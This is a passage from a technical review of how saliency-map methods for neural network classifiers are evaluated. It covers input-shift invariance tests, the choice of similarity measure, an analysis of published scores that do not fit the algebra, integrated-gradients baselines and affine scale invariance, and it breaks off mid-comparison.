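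*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) compares the two measures directly. Its benchmark applies ordinary changes to images, such as rotation, blurring and different brightness, and compares networks at different stages of training. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when the prediction stays the same, and sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when it changes. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity.

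They chose SSIM because it reflects how people perceive images, then repeated the calculation with rank correlation. The main paper calls this second measure Pearson correlation, but the supplement reports Spearman's. The table gives average COSE scores in per cent. BlurIG and Guided IG are versions of integrated gradients that follow other paths, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | With SSIM | With Spearman's ρ | Difference |
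|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66 | 77.84 | +13.18 |
| BlurIG | 63.23 | 62.91 | −0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33 | 59.60 | −1.73 |
| LIME | 60.11 | 66.88 | +6.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94 | 58.65 | +0.71 |
| Guided IG | 54.73 | 56.03 | +1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59 | 56.41 | +1.82 |

Daroya and colleagues call the results very similar, which fits the order of the methods better than their scores. The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.86, and Grad-CAM comes first in both. But Grad-CAM's lead over the runner-up grows from 1.4 points to 11.0, and LIME moves from fourth place to second. Grad-CAM and LIME both produce coarse maps, but coarseness alone does not explain the difference, because Grad-CAM++ also produces coarse maps and gained less than 2 points.

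Only the consistency half of COSE resembles the shift test, and you cannot tell from a combined score which half changed. Even the consistency half measures something different from the shift test. For one flower photograph, a change in brightness gave an SSIM of 0.97 for Grad-CAM and 0.29 for integrated gradients. The network had the same weights and biases for both images, so it may have reached the same class through different computations. The comparison does support one practical rule for the shift test, that scores from different measures should never be compared with each other.

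### How the measures rate known failures

The shift test can also check the similarity measures, because the exact change in a gradient × input map is known. The next table shows four shifts of the five-pixel example, and gradient × input fails under all of them. SSIM treats the five pixels as one patch and uses the constants from COSE, C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.03.

The table also includes a distance based on *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a new form of integrated gradients. To measure stability, *FRInGe* divides each map by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) and takes the Euclidean distance between the scaled maps. D is again the largest change relative to the largest original score.

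| Shift | Effect on the scores | ρ | Top-3 overlap | SSIM | Normalised distance | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.05 | Small changes, same order | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| −1 | Large changes, new order | −0.6 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.67 | 2.2 |
| m = −x/2 | Every score halved | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.5 |
| m = −2x | Every sign reversed | −1 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 2 | 2 |

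Halving every score does not change ρ, top-k overlap or the normalised distance. It lowers SSIM, but a map with every sign reversed has a much higher SSIM than the halved map, because the reversal makes both fractions in the formula negative and their product positive. SSIM was designed for images, which have no negative brightness. An experimenter using it on signed maps should first convert both to the same positive scale, with zero at the midpoint.

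The constants in SSIM, C₁ and C₂, can also hide differences between maps when the scores are small. If a model outputs the average of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, no gradient × input score exceeds 0.0013. C₁ and C₂ are then far larger than the other terms, and SSIM is close to 1 regardless of the shift. Multiplying both maps by the same large number solves this.

### Where to draw the line

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, objected that the model randomisation test had no threshold for calling two maps similar, and proposed an SSIM of 0.99. That threshold comes from older research in which people compared low- and high-resolution images, not saliency maps, and rated pairs with an SSIM of at least 0.99 "excellent".

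Sriram and Conati applied the threshold to seven saliency methods, five image classifiers and 900 ImageNet photographs. They randomised one layer at a time and averaged 1 − SSIM over all layers and images. Every method reached the 0.01 average needed to pass, including guided backpropagation, which had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. The threshold may not be the only reason for the disagreement. Adebayo referred Sriram and Conati to later work that had found errors in the original implementation of guided backpropagation.

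Still, the threshold for passing is very low. If 16 of the 17 randomised parts of Inception v3 had no effect on the map and the last reduced SSIM to 0.8, the average change would be 0.012, and the method would pass. Sriram and Conati acknowledge that their test checks only whether the maps change at all, and that some uses may need a stricter threshold.

The same number would be a demanding threshold in the shift test, where a method has to stay above it, but it would still miss some changes. With a shift of +0.02 in the five-pixel example, SSIM is 0.998, although every gradient × input score has changed and D is 0.04. Averaging can also hide large changes in a few images. If 990 images have identical maps and 10 have an SSIM of zero, the average is exactly 0.99.

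A network that exactly compensates for the input shift needs a tolerance only for rounding error, so its threshold cannot come from studies of human perception. For a retrained network, the experimenter has to decide how much change is acceptable, and ratings of photographs are a weak basis for that decision.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have not settled on one measure. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) uses Spearman's ρ to compare an image's saliency maps before and after random parts of the image are removed. Tan adds top-1 and top-3 overlap in a later step to reduce the influence of background pixels, and scores random explanations as a baseline. The overlap measures and the baseline would both be useful in the shift test, as long as the main score still includes the background.

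*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares maps from different networks that perform about equally well. It reports top-k overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features, so that readers can check whether the choice of k affects the result. An earlier study of such networks, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), found that measures designed around what people look for in an explanation gave very different results from Euclidean distances in nearly all cases. The choice of measure could therefore decide which method appears more stable in shift tests on retrained networks.

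Two papers that both report Spearman's ρ may have calculated different things. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) replaces negative values with zero before averaging, on the grounds that they make no sense in its setting and lower the average. In the shift test, however, a negative ρ is a sign of severe failure. If half the images score 0.8 and the other half −0.6, the average is 0.1, but replacing the negative scores with zero raises it to 0.4.

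*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises the more basic concern that common robustness scores do not distinguish faults in a saliency method from faults in the network it explains. It proposes a new metric to separate the two, but using a network that compensates exactly for the input shift already does this.

Doubts about evaluation also apply to metrics that, unlike the shift test, are meant to measure whether a saliency map is right. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested eight saliency methods on ImageNet and found that several common metrics of this kind disagreed. SmoothGrad came third when they checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, but last when they multiplied the image by the map and measured how far the class score fell. They also found that a metric's result can depend on how sparse the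 maps are.

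## The published rank-correlation scores and why they disagree with the algebra

In the shift test with a compensated network, the raw gradient must have a rank correlation of exactly 1. Its published scores range from 0.03 to 0.50, and smoothing the gradient usually raises them, which should be impossible.

Zhou and colleagues used the test to compare ways of smoothing a gradient. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, and they treat it as an estimate of the gradient of a blurred version of the network. The shape of the noise distribution, called the kernel, determines the blur. They tried five kernels with SmoothGrad, with NoiseGrad, which multiplies the network's parameters by random factors close to 1, and with FusionGrad, which does both, for fifteen variants in all. Because NoiseGrad and FusionGrad took three to four minutes per image on average, the comparison used 1,000 randomly chosen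 images.

The MNIST model was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with 200 hidden units and 10 outputs. The model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was a convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. Both networks trained for 20 epochs. The table gives the rank correlations, where higher counts as better.

| Method | MNIST, Gaussian kernel | MNIST, range over kernels | CIFAR-10, Gaussian kernel | CIFAR-10, range over kernels |
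|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.5016 | – | 0.0262 | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5921 | 0.5921 to 0.5972 | 0.0295 | 0.0295 to 0.0772 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.5031 | 0.5030 to 0.5056 | 0.0272 | 0.0208 to 0.0276 |
| FusionGrad | 0.5380 | 0.2805 to 0.5392 | 0.0251 | 0.0211 to 0.0260 |

On MNIST, 14 of the 15 variants score higher than the raw gradient. The exception, at 0.2805, is FusionGrad with what Zhou and colleagues call the Poisson kernel. That kernel has the formula of the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean, so a few very large random factors may have dominated the average.

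SmoothGrad's score on MNIST also rises with the amount of Gaussian noise, from 0.5217 at 10 per cent of the pixel range to 0.5584 at 20 per cent and 0.5922 at 30 per cent.

The CIFAR-10 scores are close to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so ρ between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.018 if the values are independent. The average over 1,000 images would then have a standard deviation of only 0.0006. A score of 0.026 is clearly above that, but the two maps are still almost uncorrelated.

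### What the fifteen variants should have scored

The MLP has no padding and no shared biases, so the bias correction is exact and the raw gradient has to score 1 on every image.

SmoothGrad also scores 1 if both runs use the same random draws and a little less if they don't, so it could at best tie with the raw gradient. The shift doesn't change its noise width, because Zhou and colleagues set the width from the difference between the dataset's highest and mean pixel values, and a uniform shift moves both equally. Any ranking of the five kernels would therefore reflect only their sampling error.

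NoiseGrad can fail even with identical random draws, because it disturbs the bias correction itself. Take a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b₁, whose compensated bias is b₁ − w·m. Suppose NoiseGrad multiplies weight i by ηᵢ and the bias by η₀. The compensated neuron then differs from the original one by

Σ wᵢmᵢ(ηᵢ − η₀)

The error is zero for every shift only if all the factors are equal. With random weights, a shift of −1 and factors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error is about 85 per cent of the neuron's typical activation for an MNIST digit. It is negligible if the factors stay within 1 per cent of 1. The error disappears if a separate layer subtracts the shift instead and NoiseGrad does not change that layer. NoiseGrad's result therefore depends on how the experimenter builds the compensated network, as LRP's and FusionGrad's do.

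None of this could put a smoothed gradient above the raw one.

### The AdaptGrad scores

The later paper *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the noise in SmoothGrad's maps to noisy copies that leave the valid pixel range. SmoothGrad gives every pixel the same noise width, so about half the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black. AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own width, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range.

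Papernotes' *AdaptGrad*, a web summary of the paper, lists these invariance scores for an MLP on MNIST:

| Method | Invariance |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.3483 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.3484 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.3613 |

The secondary source marks lower scores as better, whereas higher was better in the 2024 preprint. A secondary source is weak evidence for the direction, but the raw gradient's score is wrong either way, since it should be 1 if it is a rank correlation and 0 if it is a distance between the maps. If the three scores are distances, their order would at least be consistent with the algebra, with the raw gradient best and the smoothed ones equal or worse.

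AdaptGrad's score is almost the same as the raw gradient's because AdaptGrad hardly changes the input. By the formula in Papernotes, at the recommended setting a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 gets a noise width of about 0.22, a pixel of 0.1 gets 0.045, and a black or fully white pixel gets none. Most of an MNIST digit is black, so AdaptGrad's map should stay close to the raw gradient.

AdaptGrad should pass the test for a uniform shift if the experimenter shifts the pixel range with the data and uses the same random draws. It fails for a patterned shift. If a checkerboard raises some black pixels to 0.3 while others stay at 0, the raised pixels are no longer at the edge of the range, so they get a noise width of 0.13. The second map then averages the gradient over inputs that were not used for the first. The minimum-pixel baseline for integrated gradients fails for the same reason.

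The raw gradient's score also varies too much to be a property of the method. It is 0.50 for one MLP on MNIST, 0.35 for another and 0.03 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

### If the experiment left out the bias correction

Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the invariance test as applying "constant data offsets in datasets with the same model architecture". They do not give the size of the shift or say whether they corrected the bias or trained a second network, so the explanations below are inferences from the scores.

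The published scores may come from feeding shifted images to the original network without adjusting its biases. The raw gradient then need not stay the same, because the network is responding to a different input. A rough calculation, made for this comparison, estimates how far the score would fall.

In an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the gradient is a sum over the active hidden units. Each active unit contributes its first-layer weights multiplied by its output weight. Two gradient maps from the same network are similar to the extent that the same units are active for both inputs.

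Suppose the weights are random, pixels range from 0 to 1 and the shift is −1. For an MNIST digit with typical brightness and contrast, the squared pixel values add up to about 88 before the shift and 667 after it. The dot product of the two stored images is about −15, so the cosine of the angle between them, c, is −0.06. The probability that a random hidden unit is on for both is

¼ + arcsin(c)/(2π) = 0.24

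Each image switches on about half the units, so the correlation between the two gradients is 0.24/0.5, or 0.48. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a Spearman's ρ of 0.46, compared with the reported score of 0.50.

Smoothing raises the estimate. SmoothGrad replaces each unit's on-or-off state with p, the share of noisy copies for which the unit is on. The correlation becomes

E[p₁p₂] / √(E[p₁²] E[p₂²])

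where p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after the shift, and E is the average over hidden units. As the noise grows, both shares move towards one half, and the two maps become more alike. The next table compares this estimate with the scores that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Noise, as a share of the pixel range | Estimated ρ without compensation | Reported ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.5016 |
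| 10 per cent | 0.51 | 0.5217 |
| 20 per cent | 0.56 | 0.5584 |
| 30 per cent | 0.61 | 0.5922 |

The match is surprisingly good for a calculation that uses none of the reported scores, but it doesn't prove that the correction was missing. The weights of a trained network are not random, and the estimate depends on the shift. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used a shift of −1, which is also the default in Quantus, but a shift of +1 would give 0.70 for the raw gradient.

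A programming error could have a similar effect. If the code added w·m to the bias instead of subtracting it, the network would behave as if the shift were twice as large. The estimate for the raw gradient would then be 0.41, and smoothing would again appear to help.

The low CIFAR-10 score also fits a missing correction. If a ReLU follows every layer of the convolutional network except the last, the gradient passes through four sets of ReLUs. If the shift changed half the active units in each set, independently of the others, the correlation would fall to about (½)⁴, or 0.06. The network also has two max-pooling layers, which pass the gradient back only to the position with the highest value. A uniform shift changes every position in a first-layer filter's output equally, so without padding the first pooling layer still picks the same position, but the second may not. If the second picked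 one of four positions at random, the correlation would fall to about 0.016. The reported 0.026 lies between these two rough estimates.

If this explanation is right, a higher score does not mean a better saliency method. With enough noise, every hidden unit would be on for about half the copies of any image. The score would approach 1, but the MLP's map for a given class would be the same for every digit.

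### If the experiment retrained the network

The phrase "same model architecture" more naturally suggests two networks with the same layers, one trained on the original data and the other on the shifted data. The proof of invariance doesn't cover such a pair. Their gradients, which measure how the class scores change around an image, can differ even if both networks give the correct class the highest score on every test image.

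Two networks trained on the same data already have different gradients if they start from different random weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) found in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that this makes the gradients of image classifiers fluctuate considerably, and that it also affects integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

The shift also changes how the network learns. For a given error signal, one step of gradient descent on a single image changes a first-layer activation for that image in proportion to the sum of the squared pixel values, plus 1 for the bias. The typical digit above has a sum of 88 before a shift of −1 and 667 after it, so the same step changes the activation about 7.5 times as much after the shift. Even if a pair of networks started out perfectly compensated, they would generally no longer be so after the first step.

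**Pixels that are always black** show the difference most clearly. In gradient descent, the weight from pixel i to hidden unit j changes at each step by

Δwⱼᵢ = −η δⱼ xᵢ

where η is now the learning rate and δⱼ is the error signal at the unit. In the 0-to-1 encoding, a pixel in the corner of an MNIST frame is 0 in every training image, so its weights never change. They keep their random starting values, unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights a little at each step. The pixel never affects the classifier's output on the training data, but its gradient is usually not zero, because the gradient measures what would happen if the pixel stopped being black. Part of every raw gradient map for this network is therefore left over from the random start.

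After a shift of −1, the same always-black pixel is −1 in every image, and its weight to hidden unit j changes by η δⱼ. The unit's bias changes by −η δⱼ, the same amount in the opposite direction. The weights from all always-black pixels to that unit change equally. In the second map, each of these pixels' scores is therefore what remains of the random initialization plus a common amount, which moves them up or down the ranking together.

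These pixels can't explain a score of 0.50 on their own. If a tenth of the pixels had unrelated scores in the two maps, spread evenly over the ranking, and the rest kept their order, ρ would still be about 0.9. Most of the disagreement would have to come from pixels that do vary from digit to digit.

The untrained weights would also matter in an experiment without the bias correction. They have no effect while the pixels are 0, but once the pixels become −1, the network adds up all these random weights with their signs reversed.

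Retraining would also explain why smoothing raises the score. Suppose each network's gradient consists of a pattern that both networks share, with variance s across the pixels, and a part peculiar to that network, with variance n. The correlation between the two maps is then

s / (s + n)

At a score of 0.50, the two parts are equally strong. If we treat ρ as an ordinary correlation, a smoothing method that left s unchanged and cut n by 31 per cent would raise the score to 0.59, which is about SmoothGrad's score.

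Ye and Farnia (2024) found in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that smoothing makes maps more stable when the training data change, but that stronger smoothing also makes them less faithful to the raw gradient. Smoothed maps score higher in a comparison across retrained models because they are more stable, and the comparison does not measure how much fidelity they lose.

The preprint's wording thus suggests retraining, but the MNIST scores are the size one would expect from a missing bias correction. The scores alone are not enough to determine which it was.

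### Why low accuracy is not the explanation

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the scores on CIFAR-10 are so much lower because the convolutional network is only 59.22 per cent accurate. Low accuracy can't be the reason in a compensated test, because the algebra holds for any weights, even random ones.

Accuracy could affect ρ after retraining, because two weak classifiers may have learned different regularities in the data, and their gradients would then have less in common. But the CIFAR-10 experiment also uses different images and a deeper network, so comparing it with MNIST cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. Isolating that effect would require saving the same convolutional network at several stages of training and computing ρ at each stage.

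The accuracy figure, written as 0.5922, has the same four digits as the invariance score for SmoothGrad at 30 per cent noise. This may be a coincidence, since 59 per cent is a believable accuracy for such a small network, or someone may have copied the wrong number.

### How to find out which comparison was run

According to the preprint, its supplementary material contains the code and the saved model parameters. The parameters should be enough to distinguish between the possible explanations for the disagreement. Two networks will differ only in their first-layer biases if one was compensated for the shift, but in every layer if it was retrained. If there is only one network for MNIST, the experiment probably shifted the input without correcting for the shift, unless the code changes the bias while it runs.

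Anyone repeating the experiment can get the same information by setting the shift to zero. The raw gradient then scores 1 if both maps come from the same network, with or without a bias correction, and less than 1 if they come from two networks with different random starts. Increasing the shift in small steps separates the two same-network cases, because the score stays at 1 with the correction and starts to fall without it.

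### What a retrained comparison measures

Testing with a retrained classifier is useful to some people, such as an engineer who changes the pixel encoding. The engineer will often retrain the classifier, and may want to know whether the explanations that users see will change. A low score means they will, but it doesn't show why. The new random starting weights, the effect of the shift on learning and the saliency method's own dependence on the stored values can all contribute.

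Two further comparisons can separate these causes. The experimenter can train several networks on the unshifted data from different random starts, then compare their maps with each other and with those of the networks trained on shifted data. If the raw gradient has an average ρ of 0.50 in both comparisons, the shift has no detectable effect on it. If the average is 0.40 in the second, the shift has changed what the networks learn. The saliency method cannot have caused the drop, because the raw gradient is invariant.

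For gradient × input, the experimenter also needs the score from a compensated network, since that score reflects only the method's own error. If that score is 0.3, and the score between networks trained on the unshifted data is 0.5, a low score across the shift would be expected even if the shift had no effect on learning.

A reliable answer requires more than one pair of networks. Averaging over a thousand images gives a precise score for the two networks that produced the maps, but provides little evidence of what another training run would give. For example, NoiseGrad's lead of 0.0015 over the raw gradient on MNIST could easily disappear with a different random start. Ten networks for each encoding would provide 45 pairs within each encoding and 100 pairs across the shift. Each network appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the experimenter should estimate the uncertainty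 by resampling networks rather than pairs or images.

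## What passing or failing the test does not show

If a network is exactly compensated for the shift and the two maps match pixel by pixel, the saliency method does not depend on where this shift puts the zero point of the data. But the map may still be unrelated to the network.

### Useless maps that pass

A program that ignores the network and returns the same picture of a cat for every input passes the test under any shift. An edge detector also passes if the shift is uniform, because it uses differences between neighbouring pixels, and the constant cancels.

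Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show how misleading an edge detector's output can be as an explanation. They altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit's class. Their network was over 99 per cent accurate on these images and relied heavily on the corner. A smoothed edge detector traced the digit, which most people would expect to matter, but did not reveal this reliance. Integrated gradients revealed it when they averaged the maps over many training images used as baselines.

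Guided backpropagation also passes, although its maps hardly changed in the model randomisation test. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which it misses a feature completely:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Yet guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero for every input, because it discards the negative gradients that reach ReLU(x₂) in the backward pass. It also gives x₂ a score of zero in the compensated network, so it passes the test even though both scores miss x₂'s effect on the output.

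Other methods pass but assign nonzero scores to features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi analyse a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players, that averages the model's output over data points that share some of the input's values. Its scores stay the same under every shift and every change of unit. In one of their examples, the model is f = y², and the data also contain a feature x that the model does not use. For the input x = 5, y = 5, each feature gets a score of 11.25. No other data point has the value 5 for either feature, so x alone identifies the data point and therefore the output. They found the same fault in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had nonzero scores but no effect on the prediction.

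Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues call input invariance a prerequisite for reliable attribution, and they don't claim that passing the test is sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues point out that every explanation method ignores some changes to the data or the model, and that a method should be rejected if it ignores a change that matters for the task. Debugging a network, for example, requires a saliency map that depends on the network's weights, which rules out a fixed cat image, an edge detector and guided backpropagation. It therefore makes sense to run the model randomisation test alongside the shift test.

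A map can pass both tests even if its scores belong to the wrong pixels. If every score in the gradient map is moved to a different pixel, using the same rearrangement each time, the scrambled map gets exactly the same ρ as the gradient in both tests, because rank correlation does not use pixel positions. Scrambled integrated gradients would also satisfy completeness. One way to catch the error is to add a feature that the model ignores and check that its score is zero.

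A correct map can also fail the randomisation test. Sturmfels and colleagues made another version of MNIST in which the brightness of scattered noise encoded the class. Their maps for an accurate network looked just like their maps for a random one, because the pixels that mattered were scattered at random.

### Is the method at fault, or the baseline?

Integrated gradients fails the shift test with a zero baseline but passes if the baseline moves with the data, so one can argue that the failure is the user's mistake. Sturmfels and colleagues give a case in which zero is a bad baseline even before any shift. A model that predicts a patient's risk from health data has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but with a zero baseline it would get a score of zero because it does not differ from the baseline.

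Suppose the hospital instead stores blood sugar as the difference from 90 milligrams per decilitre, roughly a normal level. The same patient's value becomes −90, and a baseline of zero now represents a healthy patient. The blood sugar score is no longer zero. Integrated gradients fails the shift test, even though the second explanation is better than the first.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, treats the baseline and the straight path as parts of the rule that defines integrated gradients. On this view, the name "integrated gradients" does not fully specify a method, so a pass or fail can be interpreted only if the experimenter states the baseline. Gradient × input can also be given a baseline. Multiplying the gradient by x − x′ instead of x keeps the maps unchanged if x′ shifts with the data.

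Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues reply that the method does not determine the baseline. Someone who downloads a network may not know how its developers encoded the images, so they could misrepresent the model without noticing. Normalising the data helps only against the shifts it cancels. It is also a choice of baseline, because subtracting the mean training image makes zero stand for the average image.

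Sundararajan and colleagues' advice narrows the choice of baseline but leaves more than one option. They recommend a baseline that gives an output close to zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and if the altered photograph is the baseline, the attributions may reflect that change. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet the two conditions. The researchers prefer black, partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

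Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives and the drawbacks of each. The next table adds how each alternative would perform in the shift test, which we derived by assuming that the user takes the valid pixel range from the stored data and repeats the same random draws.

| Baseline | Uniform shift | Patterned shift | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Pass | Fail | Black parts of an object score zero |
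| Valid image farthest from the input | Pass | Fail | Contains much information about the input |
| Blurred copy of the input | Pass, except near borders padded with zeros | Fail | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform random noise | Pass | Fail | Pixels that happen to match the noise score near zero |
| Input plus Gaussian noise | Pass | Pass, unless the user clips it to the valid range | Treats neighbouring pixels as independent |
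| Average over many training images | Pass | Pass | Needs more samples for a stable result |

The blurred-copy baseline fails when the shift is a checkerboard, because blurring smooths the squares away and leaves the checkerboard in the input but not in the baseline.

Sturmfels and colleagues also compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking depended partly on how they replaced the removed pixels. They did not conclude that any baseline was best.

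The shift test can't determine which baseline to use, because two baselines can both pass and give different explanations. In the toy model f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the input (2.5, 2) gets the scores (2.5, −2) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) from a baseline of (2, 2). If each baseline shifts with the data, both sets of scores stay the same under any constant shift.

Sometimes the right baseline depends on who is asking for the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The applicant can finish school but cannot change their age, so a useful baseline uses the applicant's own age, which gives age a score of zero. They concede that choosing such a baseline and understanding its effects takes extra effort.

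### Changing the unit instead of the zero point

A constant shift is only one way to store the same data differently. Suppose a model computes

f = 3a + 2b

where a is a length in centimetres. The gradient is (3, 2), so a ranks first. If someone converts a to millimetres, every value of a becomes ten times as large, and the model needs a weight of 0.3 instead of 3 to produce the same outputs. The gradient is then (0.3, 2), and b ranks first. The gradient × input scores are 3a and 2b in the old units, and in the new ones the factors of ten cancel, so they do not change.

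The shift test and this rescaling test therefore rank the two methods in opposite order. The table shows the scores for an input with a = 1 and b = 1. The integrated gradients baseline is a = 0 and b = 0 in the original encoding, and it shifts with the data.

| How the dataset stores a | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
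| a − 1 | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 10a | (0.3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 10(a − 1) | (0.3, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |

With only two features, each reversal gives a ρ of −1. Testing only the shift would favor the gradient, while testing only the change of unit would favor gradient × input.

The gradient is still correct when an input's unit changes, because 3 per centimetre and 0.3 per millimetre are the same slope. The mistake is to rank a slope per centimetre against a slope per year or per degree. This problem is smaller for images because all pixels have the same unit. Converting pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 255 divides every slope by 255, which changes the map but not the order of its values, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps is 1.

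Some preprocessing, however, gives each pixel its own unit. For example, dividing every pixel by its standard deviation across the dataset multiplies its slope by that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.4 for a central pixel and 0.01 for one near the border, the border pixel's slope shrinks by a factor 40 times as large as the central pixel's.

The same calculation determines whether the other methods pass or fail. In this case, the experimenter multiplies one feature by a constant and divides its first-layer weights by the same constant.

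| Method | Constant shift | Rescaling one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Pass | Fail |
| LRP with the w²-rule in the first layer | Pass | Fail |
| Gradient × input, LRP with a zero root | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved with the data | Pass | Pass |
| PatternAttribution, linear neurons | Pass | Pass |

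PatternAttribution passes under a change of unit because the weight shrinks by the same factor by which the learned direction grows, provided the directions are learned again from the rescaled data. It would fail if it reused the original directions, which is one of the two repairs for neurons followed by a ReLU. The other repair, which turns the formula into a covariance within the positive cases, works for both shifts and changes of unit.

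### Affine scale invariance

Affine scale invariance, the axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate with temperature scales, covers both kinds of change. Let T replace one feature xᵢ by cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero. A method A satisfies the axiom if

A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f ∘ T⁻¹)

for every such T, where f ∘ T⁻¹ is the model that first undoes T and then applies f. With d = 0, this is a change of unit. With c = 1, it is a shift of one feature, and repeating it for each feature gives the shift test with a baseline that moves with the data.

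The axiom is more general than the shift test because it also covers changes of unit, which alter the gradient. But it is more lenient because it assumes that someone has already moved the baseline correctly, so it can't reveal that a rule such as "always use zero" is unsafe. A user who wants to check a program's default baseline still needs the version of the test that Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues propose.

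The idea comes from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin use an axiom called scale invariance, which says that nobody's share should depend on the unit used to measure their demand. This axiom and a rule for interchangeable goods together single out the Aumann-Shapley method, the counterpart of integrated gradients. Cost sharing has less need for a rule about the zero point, because zero demand means the same in any unit.

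Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, wanted to explain a change between two arbitrary points, so they needed affine scale invariance, a rule they took from the economists Sprumont and Wang. In their example, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90.

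Multiplying each change by the final slope gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. The Aumann-Shapley method gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86. These shares stay the same whether the firm records the price in euros or cents.

Sun and Sundararajan also warn against explaining a change by measuring both points from zero and subtracting the results. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂, and x₁ rises from 1 to 2 while x₂ stays at 1. The scores measured from zero are (½, ½) before and (1, 1) after. The difference is (½, ½), which gives half the credit to x₂ even though it didn't change. The scores are (1, 0) when measured directly from the first point to the second.

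Affine scale invariance alone does not determine which method to use. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that it singles out integrated gradients when combined with four other axioms, and Baseline Shapley when one of those four is replaced. Their proof turns each attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) objects that some methods satisfy the axioms used in this step but produce negative cost shares, so results about cost sharing do not carry over automatically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves the narrower result that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path that never turns back, only integrated gradients both satisfies affine scale invariance and treats interchangeable features alike.

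Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can give very different results. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Baseline Shapley gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. Shifting the inputs or changing their units cannot show which is better.

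A nonlinear change of scale can make integrated gradients and baseline Shapley disagree. For the output x₁ × x₂, with the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, both methods give each feature ½. If the first feature is instead stored as its square, and the model is adjusted so that its outputs stay the same, the input is still (1, 1) and the baseline is still zero. But integrated gradients now gives (⅓, ⅔), because the straight line it follows from baseline to input in the new encoding is a curve in the old one. Baseline Shapley still gives (½, ½), since it uses only the model's outputs for mixtures of the input and the baseline.

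Nonlinear changes of input scale are common. Digital photographs usually store brightness on a curved scale, and many models of income use its logarithm. Integrated gradients can therefore pass the shift test and still depend on how the data is encoded.

### How implementation invariance differs

Implementation invariance concerns only the inside of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by noting that a network may have more parameters than it needs, so training can end with different weights that compute the same function. The explanation should not depend on which of those weights training reached.

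They compare the network f from the guided-backpropagation example with

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

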